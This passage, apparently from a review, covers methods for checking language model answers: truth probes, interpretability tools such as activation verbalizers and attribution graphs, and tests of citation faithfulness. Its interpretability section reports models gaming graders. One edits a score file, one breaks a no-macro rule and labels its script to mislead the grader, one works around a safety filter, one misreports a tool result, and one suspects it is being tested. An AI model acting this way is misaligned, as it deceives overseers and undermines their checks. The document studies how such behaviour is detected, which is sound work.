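The first part, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores sum to one. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the second part, the confidence loss, requires one score to be near zero. The confidence loss would not work alone either, because a probe could score everything 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
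| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a new question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether an average above 0.5 means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

On ten datasets, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on labels. A test with misleading prompts gave stronger evidence that activations can retain information missing from a model's answers. When wrongly answered questions were placed before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This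 is a single case, though, because the misleading prompts didn't affect most of the models.

Contrast-consistent search uses coherence as its training goal, so it has the same weakness as a coherence check. The loss does not refer to truth, so a probe could reduce it just as well by tracking any property that one version of each pair has and the other lacks, such as matching the opinion of a person mentioned in the prompt.

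Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied simpler statements, partly because other researchers had found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences containing "not". They used Llama 2 models and sentences about cities, Spanish words and numbers, including negated versions. Their *mass-mean probe* needs almost no training. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements, μ⁻, from that of the true ones, μ⁺, and uses the difference as its weights:

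θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,  p = σ(θ·h)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts the sum to a score, and h is the hidden state minus the dataset mean. If truth corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, θ estimates that direction. Logistic regression can find a different direction because it also adjusts its weights to cancel out other features that vary in the training set.

In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were only detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, so the most probable sentence is false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets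 where truth and probability conflict. The truth probes must therefore have used more than plausibility. But the statements were all uncontroversial, so the results don't show whether the probes detected what is true or what is commonly believed.

### Which token to read

Early probes usually read the last token of the answer or of the prompt. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that information about correctness is concentrated in the *exact answer tokens*. VentureBeat's *Study finds LLMs can identify their own mistakes* describes these as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city with cold winters", they are the tokens of "Canberra". The final full stop comes after two other claims, so its hidden state may contain less information about the capital.

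Orgad and colleagues tested four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 on ten datasets. The probe could sometimes pick out the correct answer even when the model generated a wrong one. The method is harder to use in practice because a program must first find the answer in the reply, and extraction rules introduce errors of their own.

Other probes use a token from before the model starts its answer. The probe in *No answer needed* uses the last token of the question, and its signal was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested. Such a probe can help a system decide when to search for evidence. But it can't check which answer is right, because it gives the question the same score whether the model then answers "Canberra" or "Sydney".

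In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used activations at the first output token to predict whether an answer was correct, with about 75% accuracy across six models. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, instead of logistic regression. Such accuracy figures should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, which was 69.9% for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. The best classifier based on hidden states reached 75.9%. The gain was larger for Qwen2.5 7B, from 56.7% to 78.2%.

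### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy and similar methods treat disagreement among sampled answers as a sign of error, so they miss errors that a model repeats consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these *self-consistent errors* in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each wrong answer that a model gave with greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

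Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a growing share of errors as models get larger.

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on equal numbers of each kind of error, mixed with correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on TriviaQA. They tested each probe on the dataset it had not been trained on.

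| Method | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probes on two models | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

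Semantic entropy performs far worse on self-consistent errors largely because of how they are defined. These errors all have an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary. The probe's drop in performance is more informative because it suggests that the hidden states of these errors also differ less from those of correct answers.

The last row of the table uses a *cross-model probe*. The team gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The combined score is

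score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

where s_M is the score from the first model's hidden states, s_V is the score from the verifier's, and λ is a weight chosen on validation examples. This helps because models tend to make different self-consistent errors. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The method can't be expected to help when both models have learned the same misconception.

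A large verifier can make the first model's hidden states almost unnecessary. On SciQ, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states detected its self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on a larger verifier, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the first probe. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the combined score ignored the first model's states. In these cases the method is closer to checking the answer with a more knowledgeable model than to detecting what the first model computed. Results with small verifiers are better evidence that the two models' hidden states complement each other. The probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.813 alone, but adding it to Qwen2.5-7B's probe raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845.

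### A test on the strength of clinical evidence

Probes can also test for properties other than truth. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, June 2026) examined whether hidden states indicate how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. Strength of evidence differs from truth because new trials sometimes overturn well-supported treatments.

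The dataset has 45,134 claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 have a grade of high, moderate, low or very low, converted from three grading systems. They include 395 once-standard medical practices that a trial later overturned. Tayebi Arasteh ran the claims through 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. The probe was a logistic regression with four possible outcomes, fitted to the hidden state at each claim's last token. Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to state the grade.

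The probes had a median AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.448 when the training labels were shuffled. The stated grades were close to useless.

| Median across models | Probe | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims graded correctly | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the true grade | 0.342 | −0.034 | 0.075 |

The average gap in accuracy was 25.4 percentage points without examples and 27.4 with them. Six models gave no usable grades without examples, and Tayebi Arasteh left them out of that comparison.

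These accuracy figures overstate what the probes achieved. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the typical probe. The probes had learned from the training labels how common each grade was, information the models didn't have. The rank correlations are a fairer comparison because they measure whether stronger evidence gets a higher grade, and the probes still did better on them.

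The grading scale also put the models at a disadvantage. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of medical trials. For these claims, "moderate", "low" and "very low" meant the top, middle and bottom bands of that collection when its trials were ranked by an automatic assessment of their risk of bias. A model couldn't have inferred this from a question about the strength of the evidence. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that other prompts or light fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

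The study's controls make it less clear what the probes detected. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences reached an AUROC of 0.789, higher than any of the probes. Adding the hidden states lowered its AUROC by 5.6 points on average and raised it for none of the 22 models. The probes did score 11.3 points higher than a classifier based on claim length, hedging words and word rarity, so they were detecting more than cautious or unusual language.

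The signal also didn't transfer to new grading systems or topics. Probes trained on two of the grading systems had a median AUROC of 0.520 on the third, close to guessing. On topics left out of training, the median was 0.580. Larger models didn't have a clearer signal either. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC fell from 0.757 for the smallest model to 0.704 for the 14-billion-parameter model. This drop would be odd if the probes were detecting real knowledge about medical evidence.

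Tayebi Arasteh also built a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated. On those claims, the direction that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance (0.504), so the probes were not simply detecting true claims.

The study gives good reason not to trust the grades these models stated. It is only weak evidence that the models represent how well a claim is supported, since the probes mostly detected differences in vocabulary. A clinic could flag weakly supported claims about as well with a word-based classifier as with a probe, and the classifier doesn't need access to the model's weights.

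### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

A probe can decode a property from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that property to produce its answer, a warning that Villuri and colleagues credit to Belinkov. They also cite Hewitt and Liang, who argued that a probe's accuracy should be compared with a control because the probe might be learning the task on its own.

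Hewitt and Liang's *control tasks* keep the hidden states but replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, for example by assigning each word a random category. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check by shuffling their true and false labels. Their classifier fitted 62.5% of the shuffled training labels and 86.4% of the real ones, so it was memorising some examples but couldn't have reached 86.4% by memorising alone.

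Testing a probe on random labels can't rule out that it detects wording, because wording is unrelated to random labels too. Researchers check for this by comparing the probe with classifiers given only the text, as Tayebi Arasteh did. Villuri and colleagues made the same comparison on their logic problems and got a different result. The probe on their smallest model had an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text encoder. Even when the false conclusions used essentially the same words as the true ones in a different order, the probe reached 0.897.

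They also wrote a task in which the wording of a statement doesn't reveal whether it is true. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model must judge a statement about where the ant ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another problem, so a classifier given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The probe scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for the model to follow.

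When models wrote their own answers instead of judging supplied ones, however, a classifier using ten features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes on new data. Automatic rules for labelling answers as correct also created signals that didn't reflect correctness, and these persisted on new data. Claims about hidden knowledge based on generated answers therefore need a text-only baseline and carefully checked labels.

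None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. To test that, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to the hidden states of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it normally labels a true one, or labels a true statement FALSE as confidently as it normally labels a false one.

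A mass-mean direction from sentences about cities and their negations had an effect on the 13-billion-parameter model of 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. A direction from logistic regression had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. A probe's classification accuracy therefore doesn't indicate how strongly its direction affects the model's output.

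A strong effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. The mass-mean direction for likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the same model, even though it was generally a poor guide to truth. It may have had these effects because likely Spanish translations in the test were nearly always the true ones. The prompt also asked for a verdict on each statement, so the experiment shows that the model can use the direction to judge statements, but not that it does so when writing its own answers.

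Tayebi Arasteh tried a similar intervention on six models, using the direction for evidence strength. This direction changed the certainty expressed in their answers no more than a random direction did.

A probe can be useful for flagging answers for review whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects, provided the probe beats a text-only classifier on the kind of answers it will check. The claim that a model wrote "Sydney" despite having computed that this was false is much stronger and needs evidence from interventions as well as a low probe score. Even then, the low score may reflect something that accompanies falsehood in the training data, as stress tests of lie detectors have found.

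## Checks with interpretability tools

The argument for interpretability tools is that a check should describe what the model was computing, not only score a property that someone chose in advance. For example, a low probe score for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" doesn't show whether the model had computed "Canberra", copied "Sydney" from a passage or never represented another answer.

Investigators often don't know which property to look for. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this with a tool that puts activations into words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). For one message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the model had reached that word. The model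 still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. To find this with a probe, they would first have had to guess that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker.

### What each tool takes in and returns

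A *sparse autoencoder* takes in one hidden state and returns a short list of *features*, each with a strength. It approximates the hidden state h as

h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which most strengths are zero. The features start out without names. People or another model name each one from the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose logits it raises. A label such as "capital cities" is therefore an interpretation, and a concept that the autoencoder never learned can't appear in the list.

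An *attribution graph* is a network that shows the estimated influences leading from the prompt, through the model's features, to one output token, such as "Canberra". To build it, a program finds the features that were active as the model processed the text, then uses gradients to estimate how much each one affected later features and the token's logit. The graph covers only one transcript, and testing its estimated links requires changing a feature and running the model again.

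The *Jacobian lens* takes in a hidden state and returns a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes how to build it. Researchers calculate how a small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ would change the final hidden states at that position and later ones. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J_ℓ, which they combine with the model's usual last step:

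lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J_ℓh))

The words at the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking are those that the internal state h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The older *logit lens* omits J_ℓ. The basic Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token.

An *activation oracle* takes in hidden states and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and returns an answer in words. It is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The hidden states replace placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, and researchers train the oracle on examples with known answers. An *activation verbalizer* takes in one hidden state without a question and returns an open-ended description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on pre-release tests, calls its verbalizers "activation oracles". Anthropic changed the name in its *System Card* (2026)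 for Claude Mythos Preview.

Nobody has a set of hidden states with correct descriptions to train a verbalizer on. A *natural language autoencoder* gets around this by pairing the verbalizer (AV) with a *reconstructor* (AR), which turns the description back into a hidden state. Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the text that AV writes for h

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average hidden state. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. Their autoencoders reached fractions of 0.6 to 0.8.

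A high fraction shows that a description carries information about the hidden state, but not that every sentence in it is true. The descriptions sound like thoughts partly because both parts were first trained on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text.

### Answers that differ from the computation

The Opus 4.6 card describes a failure that Anthropic calls *answer thrashing*. During training, the model was calculating the area S of a triangle. It reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It then recalculated 24 and wrote 48 several more times. In between, it wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and said that a demon had possessed it. Its final response derived S = 24 but gave the area as 48 cm².

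The correct answer was 24, but the model had received a higher reward for answering 48 during training because the label was wrong. Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature, which was already active while the model read the problem. A verbalizer applied to a token in the problem returned a description of a classic geometry problem with the standard answer 48. Both results are consistent with the model having memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its calculation. The tools helped explain the contradiction, which was already plain in the text.

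In another test, the model gave a correct answer but a false account of its source. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which raised the suspicion that the model meant to mislead the user.

The attribution graph suggested a less worrying cause. The model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and this influenced the reply more than the 92 in the tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception at the misreported answer but not before it, so they concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning it. Checking the reply against the cited tool result would have caught the mismatch without explaining it, and checking only that the answer was correct would have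 missed it.

Other cases come closer to deliberate deception. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The Jacobian lens returned "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a task in which Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The verbalizer described this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had not written that this was its purpose.

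### What an active feature says about intent

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a program to search training transcripts. It flagged transcripts where a feature for deception, unsafe behaviour or another listed concept was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. A Claude model grouped the results and removed uninteresting ones, such as stories about deception, and people read the most worrying groups. The method finds cases to investigate, but the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaved, because the threshold is relative to the comparison set.

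Two tools can also give different impressions of the same event. A safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a version that would let the user add the setting at launch. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active as it did so, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented getting around a check without representing it as wrong. That is plausible, but someone who used only one of the tools might have reached a different conclusion about the model's honesty.

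An active feature does not necessarily cause the behaviour it accompanies. While Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Strengthening that feature made the model search less, often because it refused to continue, whereas strengthening a feature that drove the search would be expected to make the model search more.

These cases all come from Anthropic's audits of its own models, which outsiders can't repeat without the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, continues this practice with large-scale monitoring of activations, and reports preliminary evidence that the model takes graders into account without writing that it does.

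### Models that compare an output with their own plan

Some models may be able to make this kind of comparison themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", in as the model's reply. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident.

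A model could give this answer by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was unlikely. To test whether it also used its earlier activations, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the original sentence, before the forced word. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding a different word's vector didn't have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" vector after the forced reply. This suggests that the model compares what it said with an earlier internal prediction of what it would say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The complaints about writing 48 by accident may reflect a similar comparison.

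This ability is unreliable. In a separate experiment, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that he might insert a concept into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and insertion strength, it detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an insertion, so a report is more informative than a denial. Lindsey also warns that the mechanisms may be shallow and specialised. Even a model that perfectly recognised its own intentions would accept "Sydney" if it had planned that answer.

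### Testing the descriptions

Researchers can test a description of a hidden state by changing that state and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Anthropic asked a Claude model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens returned "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model must therefore have used something close to the concept of a spider to reach its original answer.

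The lens reveals only part of what a model computes. When Anthropic removed the patterns the lens finds, the model could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it could still write fluently and find facts in a passage. Anthropic says recalling simple facts doesn't normally involve these patterns either, so the lens may reveal little about an answer the model remembers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens shows which variables are present but not how the model computes them.

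In an outside test, however, the older logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*). The J-lens may still work on the Claude models, which are far larger and newer than GPT-2, but this result is a reason not to assume that it works on every model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description of that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house". But replacing the hidden state with the vector for the edited text, a form of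 activation patching, didn't change the rhyme, so the descriptions captured only part of what the model used.

They also checked that the verbalizer wasn't passing information to the reconstructor in a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French caused only small losses in reconstruction, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

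### Invented details and blind spots

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers often made false claims about the text, and that these claims didn't become rarer as training went on. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

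All these tests check claims about the text by comparing them with the original. There is no original to compare with a claim that a model was "trying to mislead the grader", so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings with another method.

Oracles have another weakness, because the question can suggest an answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rewording changed oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. A verbalizer gets no such hint, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a "yes" to "Is the user Russian?".

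A model trained to read hidden states can also leave out the most important information. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which each had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and had to avoid saying it. They then trained oracles on these copies' hidden states. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy did worst at reading that copy, though it might have been expected to do best. The table shows results for copies that gave clues and had trained only on the game.

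| Oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| On the original model | 94% | 99% |
| On a copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| On a copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still find the word in the oracle's hidden states, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. All the oracles did worse on copies that refused to discuss their word, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

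This is a problem for audits because training a reader on the model under investigation seems the natural choice. Natural language autoencoders have a different training goal, but they might still fail in the same way. If a concept is present in every hidden state, the reconstructor can learn to add it each time, so the reconstruction is no less accurate when the verbalizer never mentions it.

### Striking cases and measured rates

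The thrashing case shows that a model can compute one answer and write another, but not how often this happens. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong training labels and never saw it in ordinary pilot use. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing and in about 0.5% of training episodes, but many of those episodes showed no distress, so the 0.5% figure doesn't measure how often thrashing occurs.

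The rates researchers have measured depend heavily on the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test without writing so. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure also rose and fell as expected when they made tests more realistic or steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. These results support comparisons between conditions, but not the 26% figure, since sampling more tokens would raise it. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test.

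In an auditing exercise with a known answer, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored its responses, then had an AI agent look for the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

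The compute these tools need also limits their use as routine checks. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders need much less compute, so they could select the passages for a verbalizer to describe.

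## Whether a supporting source must be the one the model used

Suppose the model in the Canberra example learned the capital of Australia during training. It writes "Canberra" from memory and adds [2] because passage 2 contains the same name. A reader who opens passage 2 finds that it supports the answer. Researchers disagree about whether anything is wrong with this citation.

If a cited passage supports the answer but the model didn't use it, Wallat and colleagues would call the citation correct but not faithful. They call this *post-rationalisation*.

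In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that caused it. They applied the second term to training data, but other researchers now also use it for passages in the prompt.

### The case for support alone

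Readers can't see whether a model used the source it cites, and they don't expect human writers to cite only the sources they learned from. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it has done nothing wrong, because the reference is there so that readers can check the date.

A source that the model didn't use may even be better evidence than one it did. If the model copied its answer from the cited passage, the two amount to one piece of evidence, but if it learned the answer from other texts, the passage confirms it separately. An unused passage can therefore support a claim, unless the model could have found an agreeing passage for whatever it wrote. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go too far when they argue, in *Cited but Unused*, that a passage never supports a claim it didn't produce.

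Requiring faithful citation would also rule out the practical method of finding citations with a separate search after the answer is written, which Wallat and colleagues class as unfaithful by design. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add or check citations after drafting. Citations added or checked afterwards covered more of the answer and were about as accurate. Citing afterwards does need good retrieval, which Saxena and colleagues found to be the main influence on citation quality in both kinds of system. In the older ALCE benchmark, passages attached to answers written from memory supported only about a quarter of the sentences.

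### The case for faithful citation

A citation such as [2] suggests to readers that passage 2 supports the answer and that the system consulted it, so readers who trust the passage have a reason to trust the answer. But if the answer came from the model's memory, the model might have written the same thing even if passage 2 had contradicted it. This matters most when a document is too long or technical for readers to check, because they then depend on the system having read it.

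Post-rationalisation can also hide disagreement among the retrieved sources. A model that generates an answer first and then searches for a supporting citation may leave out a retrieved passage that contradicts the answer, so the reader sees only the source that agrees.

A related problem arises when one sentence combines a cited source with the model's memory. *CiteEval* (2025) describes a sentence that contrasts a network hub, which repeats everything it receives, with a switch, which directs traffic. The cited source supports only the part about the hub, and the rest came from the model's memory, but the citation lends credibility to both parts. *CiteEval* therefore reserves the citation number 0 for facts from memory. Wallat and colleagues similarly suggest that a faithful model should cite itself or leave out the citation when it answers from memory. Such labels would satisfy both sides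 only if someone could determine when the model had used its memory.

### Removing evidence

One family of tests removes text from the prompt and measures the change in the answer's probability. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, usually treat each sentence of the supplied documents as a separate source. A program removes random sets of sentences and, for each set, computes the probability f(v) that the model would still give its original answer. Here v lists a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one removed. The program then fits a simple approximation:

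log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of sentence i. Suppose the Canberra answer has a probability of 0.90 with passage 2 and 0.50 without it, whatever else the program removes. The left-hand side is 2.2 when the passage is present and 0 when it is missing, so passage 2 gets a weight of about 2.2 and the others get about zero. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero and needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

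Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in documents. When the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Zhuang and colleagues ran a simpler removal test on their StartLux models in 2026. They deleted one supporting sentence from the evidence for a factual claim, or one supporting paragraph from the evidence for a question that draws on several documents. The probability of the supported answer fell in 90% to 97% of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average, depending on the model and test. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing an irrelevant paragraph changed the probability by less than 0.015 on average. The answers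 therefore depended on the relevant evidence. But these models choose among listed options and don't cite sources, so the result doesn't show that a model's citations point to the evidence it used.

Removal tests can also miss a source the model used. If passage 1 names the capital too, deleting passage 2 may hardly change the answer's probability, even if the model took the name from passage 2. The same can happen if the model could also produce the answer from its training. A fall in probability doesn't prove that the answer came from the deleted passage either, because a passage can raise the probability of an answer the model would have given without it.

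### Changing a fact in the evidence

Abbas and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by replacing a fact instead of deleting it. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, change it everywhere in the passages, and ask the question again. If every mention of 1927 in the Canberra passages became 1953, a model that answered 1953 would be following the passages, and one that still answered 1927 would be using its memory. They discard cases where the new answer gives neither number, and most cases where it gives both.

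Researchers tested six models on 800 factual questions each. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 15.7%. Most answers therefore followed the passages, even when the result was absurd, as when one model reported that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967.

These rates depend on how implausible the new value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Rejecting an impossible date is sensible, so the test partly measures resistance to bad evidence. An earlier version of the test also left the original value in passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", where the model could still read it. Fixing this roughly halved the rates.

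Abbas and colleagues used the labels from this test to judge other methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite did no better than chance at distinguishing answers from memory from answers based on the passages (AUROC 0.507). Deleting one passage at a time did little better, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and their AUROC averaged 0.79.

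Even those signals mostly detected whether the model could answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but its answer matched the edited passage for 191 of them. The ability to answer from memory is therefore weak evidence that the model did so. On all six models, most of the citations flagged as unfaithful were false alarms.

Entailment classifiers also performed at about chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks can't detect this failure, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary passages, but in their experiment they had edited the remembered value out of every passage, so a careful reader would have rejected those citations. The classifiers missed the changed numbers, which is a weakness of the classifiers and not of support checks in general.

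### Moving the citation without changing the answer

In the Heath Ledger example, Khan and Bhuyan moved a citation by adding a few words of the answer to another passage. Wallat and colleagues had introduced this test with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to cite documents. Among the new answers that repeated the added phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

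Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. When they counted any citation to such a document, planting appeared to work 79% to 90% of the time. But the rate was 100% with nothing planted, because they had selected those documents for having citations. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the rate was 11% to 20%. For relevant but uncited passages, it was 9% to 15% on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 2.9% on web pages, so a model has no single rate.

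The planting test shows that matching words can change which passage a model cites, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken the answer from the original passage both times and changed only the citation. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as obeying an instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this applies.

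### Activation patching

Researchers can use *activation patching* to trace the computation that leads a model to add a citation. They run the model on two nearly identical prompts that lead to different behaviour, copy one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the behaviour changes.

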